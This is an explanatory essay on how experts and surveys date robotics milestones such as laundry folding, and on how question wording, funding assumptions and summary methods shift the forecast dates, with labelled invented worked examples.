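# How roboticists date future milestones, and how the wording of the question changes the answer

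## What it means to date a robotics milestone

A robotics milestone is a stated achievement for a robot, such as folding laundry, wiring a new house or doing most manual work. Dating one means predicting the year it will happen, or how likely it is to happen by a given year. Survey researchers have collected these predictions from thousands of AI experts, and journalists ask for them at robotics conferences. The answers for a single milestone can differ by decades, partly because of how the question is worded.

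On 25 March 2026, a panel at the annual Boao Forum for Asia in Hainan, China, discussed how long humanoid robots would need to reach their "ChatGPT moment". According to CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream*, Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the robot company Daxiao Robotics, said it could come in as little as two years, while Shao Hao, chief expert at the phone maker Vivo's robotics lab, thought it would take closer to a decade. Liu's *Android Breakout Moment Could Take Two to 10 Years* reports that Chen Jianyu, founder of the humanoid maker Robot Era, expects "meaningful progress" within five to ten years. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *人形機器人「ChatGPT時刻」何時到* (2026), says Chen gave five years as his answer if he had to name a time. In the same report, Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of Baidu, said that robots will gradually get better at dealing with the physical world and that no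 ChatGPT moment will come.

The answers range from two to ten years, plus one refusal, but panellists who gave different dates may not disagree, because they may have been dating different events. CNA explains the phrase as a breakthrough to mass adoption, and Caixin Global's *Bringing Humanoid Robots to Market* (2026) describes the same panel as predicting when humanoids will "hit the market at scale". Chen meant a stage before robots reach the market, when a robot can reliably carry out instructions in places it has never been. 陳, in *博鰲論壇聚焦人形機器人*, adds that Chen's ideal robot would do this in any home without extra data collection or training. 聯合新聞網 says the phrase usually refers to an AI showing startling human traits, such as humour or self-awareness.

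Their reasoning also differed. Wang based his forecast on data. The industry has about 100,000 hours of recorded robot interaction, and he expects ten million by 2027. He puts the turning point at hundreds of millions, which he thinks could follow within the two years. His forecast therefore estimates when the industry will have enough data, and assumes that this amount will be sufficient. According to 陳, Wang himself stressed that robotics does not yet have the assurance large language models have that more scale brings better performance. Shao argued by analogy with the ten years between the rise of deep learning in 2012 and ChatGPT in 2022. An answer of ten more years assumes that robotics in 2026 is where deep learning was in 2012.

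One person's answers can vary in the same way. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, dated robotics' "ChatGPT moment", or the large-scale commercial use that would follow it, at least four times in fourteen months. In August 2025 he said the moment was one to five years away. *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) reports that he meant a robot that could hand a bottle of water to one person in a crowd, in an unfamiliar place. In February 2026 he said large-scale commercial use was three to five years away, or a decade at most (TechNode, 2026). By August 2026 his test was a robot that completes about 80% of what people ask of it in a household it has never seen. *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (The Next Web, 2026) gives his estimate as two to three years if things go well and five to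 ten if they do not. In October he said one to two years, and *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (China Daily, 2026) reports that he credited models like GPT-6. Only this last revision looks like a plain change of mind, since he kept the 80% benchmark and gave a reason. In the earlier revisions he changed the event as well as the date, so we can't tell how much his beliefs changed.

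### Five invented answers

Someone who has thought about when a milestone will happen usually has a range of years in mind, some more likely than others. This is a probability distribution over dates. Three points are enough to sketch it: the years by which the person gives the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Suppose five people in 2026 estimate when a robot will be able to clear a dinner table. The numbers in this example are made up.

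| Respondent | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2029 | 2034 |
| B | 2027 | 2031 | 2042 |
| C | 2028 | 2036 | 2060 |
| D | 2030 | 2041 | 2075 |
| E | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |

C gives one chance in ten by 2028, even odds by 2036, and one chance in ten that the robot is still missing after 2060. C could honestly answer "two years" if a moderator asked how soon this could happen, and "ten years" if asked by when it is as likely as not to have happened. One person's forecast could therefore produce the whole Boao range, and press accounts of the panel give no probability for any of the numbers. Wang Xiaogang's "as little as" weakly suggests that he was quoting an early point on his curve.

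One way to summarize the group's forecasts is the median, the middle value when the five 50% years are sorted, which is 2036 here. The mean is 2039, but a single extreme answer can change it greatly. If E moved from 2060 to 2200, the mean would rise to 2067 while the median stayed at 2036. However, a headline based on the median, such as "experts expect the robot by 2036", omits that the 50% years range from 2029 to 2060 and that only C chose 2036.

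A different summary uses all three points. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has run in several waves since 2016. They use a gamma distribution, which gives no probability to the past and can have a long tail into the future, and then average the curves across respondents. The result therefore reflects both each respondent's own uncertainty and the differences between respondents. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the total variation to each of these sources in the expert forecasts of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

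Suppose the table-clearing robot arrives in 2038. A gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2034, which looks bad, but a forecaster whose 90% years are as reliable as they should be will still miss about one in ten. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. It can be judged only over many milestones whose dates have passed, so a single hit or miss is little evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is.

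Researchers can also reverse the question and ask similar people how likely the robot is to exist by 2036. If wording made no difference, about half of them should answer 50% or more. If most say 30%, the forecast has changed although the event is the same, which is a framing effect. Grace and colleagues test for this by giving random halves of their respondents different versions of the question, and they have found a framing effect in every wave they report. The confusion at Boao was not a framing effect, because mass adoption and reliable work in an unfamiliar kitchen are different events and should have different dates.

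The most important distinction for robots is between feasibility and deployment. A task is feasible when a capable group could make a robot do it, whether or not anyone sells or uses such a robot. Deployment means robots doing the task in ordinary use, at a price and reliability that buyers accept. ESPAI's task questions concern feasibility. Panels and newspapers mostly discuss deployment, or switch between the two.

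*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) warns that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may prove brittle in deployment, and it assesses reliability, speed, cost and adaptability to new conditions separately. Ani Kelkar, a McKinsey partner, told reporters that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots today pays for the machine, while the rest goes to systems that keep people safe from it (Jacobs, *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*). Timing also depends on where the robots will work. Speakers at Boao placed early adoption in car and appliance factories, logistics and sorting, according to *Humanoid robots pivot to real-world use* (Ma and Chen, 2026). Shen Dou said the household might be the final step and was not sure it would come within ten years.

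### Who gets asked

Executives supply many of the dates in the news. The chairman of Ecovacs, a maker of household robots, told Yicai (2026) that he expects a robot that picks things up and loads the washing machine to enter homes within three years. Elon Musk has said that Tesla could be producing a million of its Optimus humanoids a year by 2030, while consultants at FEV, who advise robot manufacturers, forecast about a million humanoids at work worldwide by 2035. Executives know their own plans and budgets, but they also have something to sell. That interest need not always bias their dates early. Wang Xingxing, for example, gave his cautious August range the day after Unitree's shares began trading. Investors have a similar stake, and Jacobs contrasts venture-capital projections with the longer timelines that engineers describe.

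Those engineers tend to talk about particular jobs. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, whose machines already carry goods in warehouses, thinks robots can feasibly move boxes in controlled settings. He considers a robot butler out of reach because current systems are too unreliable for complex work. Researchers with long careers in the field also disagree with one another. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and co-founder of the vacuum maker iRobot, wrote in 2025 that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous however much money goes into training them. Fortune (2025) reported that his view was much discussed at an industry summit he did not attend. Zhang Yaqin, a professor of AI science at Tsinghua University, expects a ChatGPT-style breakthrough in "physical AI" in about five years (Ge, 2026, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert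 Says*).

Trained forecasters from outside robotics may know less about grippers, but they have practice in stating probabilities and tend to ask about the steps after the invention. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page of forecasts about employment, one professional forecaster points out that eliminating seven million jobs would require building a great many robots. LEAP's respondents include high-performing forecasters as well as AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which says that a recent wave covered robotics.

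The largest surveys, though, draw on machine-learning researchers, not roboticists. For the 2023 wave of ESPAI, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR, none of which is a robotics venue. About 15% took part, 2,778 people. Some researchers who publish in these venues do work on robots, but the organisers gave each respondent only four of the 39 tasks to date, chosen at random. The roughly 250 estimates for each physical task therefore come from a cross-section of AI researchers, most of whom presumably have never tried to make a robot do it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which also has a laundry item, is likewise based on a survey of machine-learning researchers.

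This is a weakness for physical tasks. A machine-learning author is well placed to guess how fast robots will get better at learning from video or demonstration, but judging whether a mechanical hand will last through ten thousand shirts takes different knowledge. Shen Dou said at Boao that the stability, durability and dexterity of the robot's body were still unsolved problems. Some respondents may not have been thinking about robot bodies at all. After testing their questions, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) thought it possible that people pictured physical manipulation when asked about automating occupations but not when asked about automating tasks, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

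Roboticists do not necessarily date milestones more accurately than machine-learning authors, and they can err by being too pessimistic. The man who devised a set of household tests for humanoids said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. His knowledge of hardware made him expect the milestones too late. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and the same caution applies to people who build robots.

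### When will robots fold laundry?

The bare question sounds clear enough, and it could mean any of these events:

- a laboratory robot folds one T-shirt, laid flat, on camera;
- a robot empties a tangled basket and folds whatever is in it as well and as fast as a person;
- a laundromat pays for a machine that folds its customers' clothes;
- a family can buy a robot that folds in their own bedroom, on a spoken request, with nobody training it there first;
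- most households leave their folding to a robot.

Jacobs reports that machines from Weave Robotics already fold laundry in several San Francisco laundromats, so on the third reading the milestone has already been reached. The last reading is close to the image that opened CNA's story on Boao, of humanoids as common as household appliances. Panellists there thought large-scale deployment was still some distance away. Kelkar described the leap as one "from watching videos of robots doing laundry to a butler in my house". Dominik Boemer of FEV said there is no clear benchmark for how much training a robot would need to go from folding shirts to doing several chores. Two respondents with identical views about robots could answer "2024" and "2050" because they read the question differently.

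Anyone who writes such a question, or has to judge a published answer to it, can start by specifying the task: which garments, how well, where, and with what instructions. The next steps are to state what respondents should assume, such as steady funding or no major disruption, and to decide whether to ask for a year, a probability or a share of the work. Once the answers are in, the next questions are why so many answers for narrow tasks fall within about twenty years, and how much of the spread comes from each respondent's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement among respondents. The last step is to compare the dates people gave for earlier milestones with what robots went on to do.

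## Specify what the robot must do and what it is told

Two research groups define laundry folding differently enough that a robot could meet one definition and fail the other. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Epoch AI, the research group behind *Where Autonomy Works*, requires the robot to fold T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets, sweaters and similar items well enough to satisfy an average person, but allows it up to ten times as long as an average human would take. A robot that folds neatly at a fifth of human speed would be fast enough for Epoch AI's definition but much too slow for ESPAI's. ESPAI's question also doesn't specify the garments, so respondents have to imagine them, and the mention of a clothing store may make them think of new stock on a clean table.

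Adding a requirement can only delay a milestone or leave its date unchanged. A robot that can fold everything in a basket can also fold the towels in it, so nobody should give towels a later date than the whole basket. But each of the two laundry wordings is stricter than the other in some respect, so a sensible respondent could put either one first.

### How each part of the specification moves the date

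Robots succeed less often with clothes that are harder to fold. According to Epoch AI, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reports that its robots fold T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time. Robots from another company, DYNA Robotics, folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the work met the quality standard. If towels count as "laundry", robots have already reached the milestone. Even Epoch AI's definition excludes clothes that need extra handling first, such as a shirt that must be unbuttoned, and including them would give a later date.

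The date also depends on whether the item or the room is new to the robot. Epoch AI calls the ability to handle new ones "transfer" and considers it the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations use robots that their developers have tuned for one task in one setting. In a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, Fu likewise describes many robot learning systems as brittle when the objects, the scene, the robot's body or the instructions change. Laundry is one of the tasks on which robots transfer better. A Physical Intelligence model can fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and DYNA's robots have folded in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. DYNA's robots also handled clothes they had not encountered, but as far as Epoch AI could tell these were new examples of familiar types. A question should therefore state whether "new" means another T-shirt or a kind of garment missing from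 the training data.

The environment affects the date of a milestone even when the robot already has information about its surroundings. The owner of a warehouse or laundromat can arrange the building around the robot and keep it that way, while a family moves the furniture and buys a different duvet. Robots should therefore be able to fold laundry at a fixed table in a laundry business before they can do the same folding in a bedroom.

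Robots from Physical Intelligence and from Figure, a maker of humanoids, take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel. Physical Intelligence's robots take at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out. DYNA's robot folds napkins at roughly 60% of human speed. None of these robots would qualify if the question required human speed. A time limit of ten times what a person takes would admit most of the simple items. The right limit depends on why someone is asking. A family that is out all day may not mind if a basket takes five hours, but a laundry business with customers waiting probably would.

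A 95% success rate means one or two badly folded items in a basket of thirty. DYNA's robot did better in a 24-hour run, folding more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success (about five failures) and no human intervention. Reaching that level on varied tasks can take far longer than getting a robot to work once. The roboticist who devised the household tests for humanoids told Scientific American that Waymo's driverless cars were on the roads in 2009, but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. He attributes the delay to reliability, but a taxi service also needs permits and customers, so reliability alone probably doesn't explain the full fifteen years. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least fifteen.

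Hardware restrictions can only delay a milestone. Epoch AI assesses whichever robot does a task best, regardless of shape, so a question that requires a humanoid should get the same date or a later one. Some questions need such a restriction. ESPAI's question about a robot winning a road race includes the words "using a bipedal robot body" because a car would otherwise qualify.

A price limit changes the question more fundamentally, because it shifts the focus from feasibility towards deployment. Figure's towel-folding humanoid costs $130,000. Epoch AI estimates that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large consumer market at around $20,000. Epoch compares this with a professional cleaner who charges $175 a visit. Weekly visits cost about $9,100 a year, so the robot would pay for itself in a little over two years. Someone who expects capable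 robots soon but cheap ones much later needs to know whether the question sets a price limit.

Human help is easy to miss in a video. Physical Intelligence's robots can fold a shirt if someone has buttoned it first. Loki Robotics, whose machines clean offices and campuses, acknowledges that many unusual situations required a remote operator. Ruling out such help gives a later date. If the question doesn't mention it, respondents must decide for themselves whether a robot with a person on call has done the job.

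### One task, several levels of success

Epoch AI combines these considerations into five levels:

| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks at this level in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen, connecting cables inside a PC |
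| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, in controlled settings | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse |

Respondents could date any of these levels for laundry. By this assessment, robots have already reached the third level but not the fifth. The placement depends on how broadly Epoch AI defined the task. If the task covered only towels, DYNA's towel business would probably count as a deployment. Laundry stayed at the laboratory level because the task included a wider range of clothing.

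The specification for furniture assembly is demanding. The robot must build something comparable to an IKEA dressing table, sound enough for normal use, without having trained on that model. It may take at most four times as long as an average person. The closest attempt Epoch AI found was a Berkeley robot that positions planks for a simple shelf. It handles one type of plank, a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has purpose-built handles. A question about when a robot will "help assemble furniture" could count that demonstration as a success, but most of the work remains under the stricter definition.

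### Two meanings of "only simple specifications"

Suppose a survey asks when robots will do household chores "given only simple specifications". Some respondents will take the phrase to mean that the robot has to meet a simple standard, in a short job that is easy to check, such as folding ten towels into quarters. Others will take it to mean that people give the robot only brief instructions. Someone says "do the laundry", and the robot has to work out that socks go in pairs, that the wool sweater needs care and that the small shirts belong in a child's room. An easy standard should make the predicted date earlier, while brief instructions should make it later because the robot has to work out whatever the person left out.

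Suppose 100 respondents all expect robots to meet the easy standard in 2029 and to be able to do the job with brief instructions in 2041. If 60 of them think the question is about the easy standard, the median forecast is 2029, but if 60 think it is about brief instructions, the median is 2041. The median moves by twelve years although nobody's opinion has changed. With an even split, the mean is 2035, a year that none of them gave. The survey has merged two forecasts, and the organisers can't separate them unless they also asked how each person understood the question.

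The length of an instruction matters less than how much the robot has to work out. "Fold these towels in half" is short but leaves little to infer. A LEGO set comes with a long booklet, but the robot still needs skill to follow it.

People can also instruct a robot by showing it what to do. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* describes GEN-1.5, a robot model that the company Generalist released in August 2026. It can attempt a new task right after one physical demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Across ten simple tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After the developers made ten small updates to the model using five minutes of data, the average rose to 83%. If a question requires 80% success, the system meets the requirement only if the question permits those updates.

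### The physical tasks in ESPAI

Four of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey need a robot body. Grace and colleagues asked when each would be feasible for a leading lab. Each date below is when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance that the task is feasible.

| Task | Key words | Left open | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Which garments, where, success rate, instructions | By 2033 |
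| LEGO | "any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions, using non-specialized robotics hardware" | Time allowed, success rate | By 2033 |
| Race | "the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" | Whether the robot knows the route or may change batteries | By 2033 |
| House wiring | "a one-sentence description of the task", "without more input from humans" | Time allowed, cost, whether the work must pass inspection | After 2033 |

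The dates are approximate because the paper plots them on charts without giving exact years. Grace and colleagues state that all but six tasks, including laundry, had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Judging by the charts, LEGO and the race are also in this group. Wiring is among the six later tasks, but its date appears to fall before 2047, the survey's date for machines that outperform people at every task. These dates are points on the averaged curve, not medians of the respondents' own 50% years. Readers can calculate the exact years and the exact number of answers for each task (roughly 250) from the anonymised answers, which are public according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It also helps to check which wave a quoted date comes from, since AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer one from 2024.

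Wiring is the only physical task with a limit on what people may tell the robot, and it has the latest date. The rest of the survey gives reason to doubt that the brief instructions caused the delay. Grace and colleagues put a similar ban on further human input in all seven tasks they added in 2023, and two of them, building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model, still reached a 50% chance by 2028. Wiring a house is also long, varied physical work, which may explain most of its later date.

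The wiring question also allows the robot "the same information you would give a human", but how much information that is depends on the human. A trained electrician needs only the plans, while a novice would also need a course. Respondents who picture an electrician are estimating when a robot will already know the trade, whereas those who picture a novice may assume it can learn from its owner's explanations.

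### A robot for less than $20,000

Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new...* asks how likely it is that someone will sell a robot for under $20,000 that learns tasks from video. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on the site put the chance at 74%. The forecast for the same question was 45% in October 2025, according to another Metaculus page (2024).

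The price condition also needs precise rules. Epoch AI lists 1X's Neo humanoid at $20,000 or $500 a month. A price of exactly $20,000 is not "under $20,000", and a rental has no purchase price unless the rules define one. Unitree's G1 humanoid already meets the price condition at $13,500, so the answer depends on what "general-purpose" and "learning new tasks via video" mean.

GEN-1.5, for example, learns from a short demonstration, sometimes by human hands. A judge would have to decide whether that counts as learning from video, whether 59% success on ten simple tasks is enough, and whether the learning software must come with the cheap robot or may run on a more expensive one. Judges could disagree for years about the same robots, with a lenient one saying well before 2030 that the milestone had been met.

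The forecasters seem aware of this. Metaculus lists "Resolution criteria uncertainties" among the factors that raise the probability, perhaps because forecasters think a loosely worded question can resolve yes in more ways. If so, the 74% is partly a forecast of how the question will be judged. The rise from 45% could reflect better robots, lower prices or a more generous reading of the rules, and we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributed.

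A yes would also tell a buyer little about whether the robot could run a household. The roboticist behind the household tests wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics* that being able to fold laundry doesn't mean today's techniques can do everything, and that truly general robots will require new ones. On Metaculus's October 2025 page, forecasters expected a robot to match a kindergartner at LEGO in March 2027, a "reliable and general" household robot in August 2032 and one that changes diapers in July 2041. Different people answered each question, so the gaps between the dates don't measure the effect of the wording alone. Still, someone asking about "a useful home robot" could mean any of the three.

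Mantic's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, which copies a different Metaculus question, defines the task more strictly. The robot must cook in at least three kitchens that it did not see in training, prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes, and fail no more than 1% of the time. The page gives a 24% chance of this before 2030. The strict wording may not be why the figure is low, since cooking is harder than many other chores. But the wording makes the forecast much easier to interpret, because it leaves less for a judge to decide.

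### The laundry question, rewritten

A version with most of the gaps filled might read:

> When will a robot first be able to do the following? An independent tester picks ten homes. In each, a resident empties thirty clean, dry items into a basket: T-shirts, trousers, sweaters, shirts, towels and socks, some of them inside out. The robot has had no training in that home or with those items, but it may have trained on the same types of clothing. The resident points to the basket and says, "Fold this and leave it on the bed." Nobody demonstrates the task, gives more instructions, operates the robot remotely or touches the clothes. Within three hours, the robot folds at least 28 of the 30 items well enough for the resident to put them away. It succeeds in at least nine of the ten homes. The robot may have any shape and cost any amount. Nobody may alter the home or the clothes to help it.

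Three hours allows six minutes an item, so speed should rarely decide the result. Folding 28 of 30 items means 93% success, between what Physical Intelligence reports for T-shirts and for jeans. Most of the difficulty lies in the mixed clothes, the unfamiliar homes and the lack of help. The robot can be far slower than ESPAI's store employee, but it works in harder conditions. Someone could reasonably give this version an earlier or a later date than ESPAI's, so a gap between the two surveys wouldn't show that opinions had changed.

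A researcher could also use this wording to measure how much brief instructions matter. A random half of the respondents would get the same text, except that the resident shows the robot how to fold one item of each type before the test. The difference between the two groups' answers would estimate how many years later respondents expect robots to pass without the demonstration.

A question this detailed may be too long for a survey. Grace and colleagues estimated that their whole survey took a median of 16 minutes, and respondents would skim if every task came with five paragraphs. If the question has to be shortened, the clauses on the clothes, the unfamiliar home and human help are the most important to keep, because today's robots differ most on those. The three-hour limit can go first, since it excludes almost nothing.

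## State what is assumed about funding, effort and events

Two roboticists can picture a laundry robot working in the same ten homes with the same thirty garments and still give different dates for it, because one assumes the research will be funded and the other doubts it. A survey writer can settle this by adding a condition, a clause that respondents must accept as true, such as "assuming adequate funding". The answer is then a conditional forecast, which covers only futures in which the funding arrives and can be far from what the respondent expects to happen.

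### When "50% by 2035" means 26%

Suppose a roboticist gives the laundry robot a 50% chance of passing the test by 2035 with adequate funding and a 10% chance without it. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the funding comes. To get her overall probability, weight each case by how likely she thinks it is:

0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26

So she gives the robot a 26% chance by 2035, about half the figure in her survey answer. She answered the survey honestly, but a headline reporting that she gives it even odds by 2035 would misrepresent her view.

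If a roboticist gives a milestone a 50% chance with funding and a 10% chance without it, her overall probability lies between 10% and 50%, depending on how likely she thinks the funding is. If she is 90% sure of the funding, her overall probability is 46%, and the condition hardly matters. If she gives the funding only a 10% chance, it is 14%. A reader who sees only the 50% can't work out her overall probability.

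A few more invented numbers show what the condition does to the date:

| Robot passes by | With funding | Without funding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 3% | 10% |
| 2035 | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| 2040 | 75% | 20% | 42% |
| 2050 | 90% | 45% | 63% |

She gives the milestone a 50% chance of happening by 2035 if funding is adequate, but by about 2044 without that assumption. Quoting the 2035 date without the words "with adequate funding" makes her forecast seem about nine years more optimistic than it is.

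Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. If nobody funds the work and no robot passes by 2035, her 50% can't be judged right or wrong, because it applied only if the work was funded. Organisers can avoid this by asking for the chance with funding, the chance without it, and the chance that the funding comes. They can then compare the average of the first two, weighted by the third, with her answer to a question that has no condition. If she answers 60% to that question, her answers are inconsistent, because no weighted average of 50% and 10% can exceed 50%.

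### Reading that the money came, or supposing that it did

Respondents can take "if the work gets adequate funding" in two ways. Some will imagine reading in the news that funders have committed the money. Others will imagine that someone supplies it by decree and nothing else changes. Only the first reading gives them evidence about how tractable the problem is, because funders talk to experts, watch demonstrations and tend to back work that looks tractable.

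The difference can be large. Suppose the same roboticist thinks it is a coin toss whether folding is tractable with today's methods or much harder than it looks:

| | If tractable | If hard |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that funders pay | 60% | 20% |
| Robot by 2035 with funding | 64% | 8% |
| Robot by 2035 without funding | 20% | 5% |

These numbers give the same 40% chance of funding as before. If she learns that the money has come, she should raise her probability that the problem is tractable from 50% to 75%, since the problem is tractable in three quarters of the cases where funders pay. Her chance of a robot by 2035 is then 0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 8%, or 50%. If she only supposes that the money has come, she has no reason to move from 50% on tractability, and her chance of a robot by 2035 is 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 8%, or 36%. The two answers differ by 14 points, although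 the wording and her initial beliefs are the same.

An investor estimating what to expect after a large funding announcement needs the 50% figure. A ministry deciding whether to pay needs the 36% figure, because its decision to pay doesn't make the problem itself any easier. When funding is set by decree, the comparison is 36% with 12.5%, so the ministry's money adds about 24 percentage points. Comparing 50% with 10% would overstate the effect as 40 points.

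The weighted sum is correct only with the figures from the news reading. If organisers use the decree figures by mistake, they get 22% instead of her actual 26%.

The arrival of funding can also be a bad sign, since governments sometimes pay for research because companies have tried and given up. If a respondent has that kind of funding in mind, her decree figure should be the higher of the two.

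Respondents can't tell from "if" or "assuming" which reading to use, so some will probably choose each. This is an inference from the wording, and the actual split is unknown. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the organisers invited some respondents, chosen at random, to comment on how they had interpreted a question. Adding the same request to a funding question would be an easy way to find out which reading people had in mind.

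A writer can also make clear in the question whether respondents should treat the funding as evidence that the problem is tractable. The wording "Suppose you read in January 2027 that a funder has committed the money" presents the funding as news, so respondents can draw that inference. To rule it out, the question could say that a foundation picked one robotics problem by lottery and that the problem was laundry, since a random choice is no evidence that the problem is tractable.

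### How much money is adequate

The phrase "adequate funding" does not specify the amount, duration or start date. One respondent may picture a university lab with $2 million a year and another a national programme. Each year of delay in funding can push the answer back a year. Someone who thinks the job needs eight years of steady work would say 2035 if the money starts in 2027 and 2040 if it starts in 2032. Some people may also take "adequate" to mean "enough to succeed", which rules out failure for lack of money, so they estimate only how long the research takes.

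The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI, 2022) contains a much clearer funding clause, written for a different purpose. Respondents had to imagine that AI research in both academic and industry labs had received half as much funding over the past decade, so that a lab with $20 million a year would have had $10 million. The clause specifies the amount, the period and the recipients. The word "imagine" also suggests the decree reading, since the budgets are smaller and nobody has to explain why.

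Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been with half the funding. AI Impacts reports a median answer of 40% less among 68 people in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and 35% less in 2022. For half as many researchers, the figures were 30% and 25%. The typical respondent therefore thought that cutting funding reduces progress, but by a smaller percentage than the cut. If research moved at a constant speed, 35–40% less progress per decade would mean that ten years of work took between fifteen and seventeen years.

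That is only a rough guide to robots, because the question was about AI in general and about the past. People's views on halving a budget are also weak evidence of what doubling it would do. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, which Grace and colleagues suspect because they received many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected.

To measure the effect of a funding clause directly, researchers would have to include it in the question for a random half of a group of roboticists and omit it for the rest. ESPAI's organisers randomly varied the answer format, but everyone who dated a task in their 2016 and 2022 questionnaires worked from the same assumption about funding, so the size of the effect among roboticists should be treated as unmeasured. The nine years in the example above are invented, and the real figure could be two or twenty.

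### What ESPAI means by "feasible"

ESPAI's task questions include an assumption about funding in their definition of "feasible". In the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires from AI Impacts, a task is feasible once "one of the best resourced labs" could make a system do it in under a year if it wanted to. Respondents are told to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

The definition excludes demand from the forecast. A respondent may believe that no leading lab will ever work on laundry folding because it pays too little, and still answer 2030. The definition also assumes there is money for the final stage of development, because the lab must be one of the richest.

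The funding assumption doesn't cover the years before the project starts. A lab can build a folding robot during 2033 only if hands, sensors and learning methods are good enough by 2032, which depends on what the whole field spends until then. Someone who expects investors to abandon robotics for a decade should therefore still give a later date.

The one-year limit may also matter more for physical tasks than for software. A lab that wants to show a robot wiring a house needs a place to wire and possibly a new kind of hand. If a supplier takes eight months to deliver the hand, the lab has only four months left to make the robot work. Respondents who work only on software could easily overlook such delays.

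There is no price limit, so a single robot would count even if it were very expensive to build. ESPAI's questions about occupations are stricter about cost, because the machine has to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". Forecasts for laundry and for retail salespeople therefore rest on different assumptions about cost, even within the same survey.

A forecast of feasibility is hard to check. If no robot folds clothes as fast as a clothing store employee by 2034, ESPAI's respondents could still have been right, because perhaps no leading lab tried. A judge would have to estimate what such a lab could have done. A robot that succeeds would settle the question, and a serious but failed attempt by a well-funded lab would be good evidence against the forecast.

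### Wars, pandemics and other disruptions

ESPAI told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when dating high-level machine intelligence, its name for machines that outperform people at every task. The survey's 2047 date for such machines is therefore conditional on no such disruption. The organisers did not attach this assumption to any other milestone, so respondents dating the laundry milestone could allow for wars and pandemics as they saw fit.

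A clause that assumes no major disruption matters more for distant milestones. Suppose a respondent sees a 1% chance each year of a disruption that stops the research for good. The chance of such a disruption is about 10% over ten years, so a forecast of 50% with the clause would still be at least 45% without it. Over fifty years the chance is about 40%, and the same forecast could fall as low as 30%. A question about folding laundry probably doesn't need the clause, but including it in a question about most manual work could move the forecast date by years.

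The clause excludes only bad surprises. Forecasts still include futures in which AI speeds up research, so they should come out earlier than a plain prediction would. Respondents also have to decide what "major" means. It might include a pandemic that closes laboratories for six months, a law against training large models, or a collapse in investment. Grace and colleagues mention the clause as one possible reason why respondents put the automation of all occupations so much later than that of all tasks. The figures were 122 years and 45 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the clause probably explains little of a gap that large.

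A question can assume conditions so favourable that the forecast applies to no real future. In a question-and-answer series from 2011–12, an interviewer emailed AI researchers to ask when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence. The interviewer asked them to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and a note under the question restated this as no wars, no disasters, and favourable political and economic development. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gave a 10% chance by 2032, 50% by 2052 and 90% by 2072.

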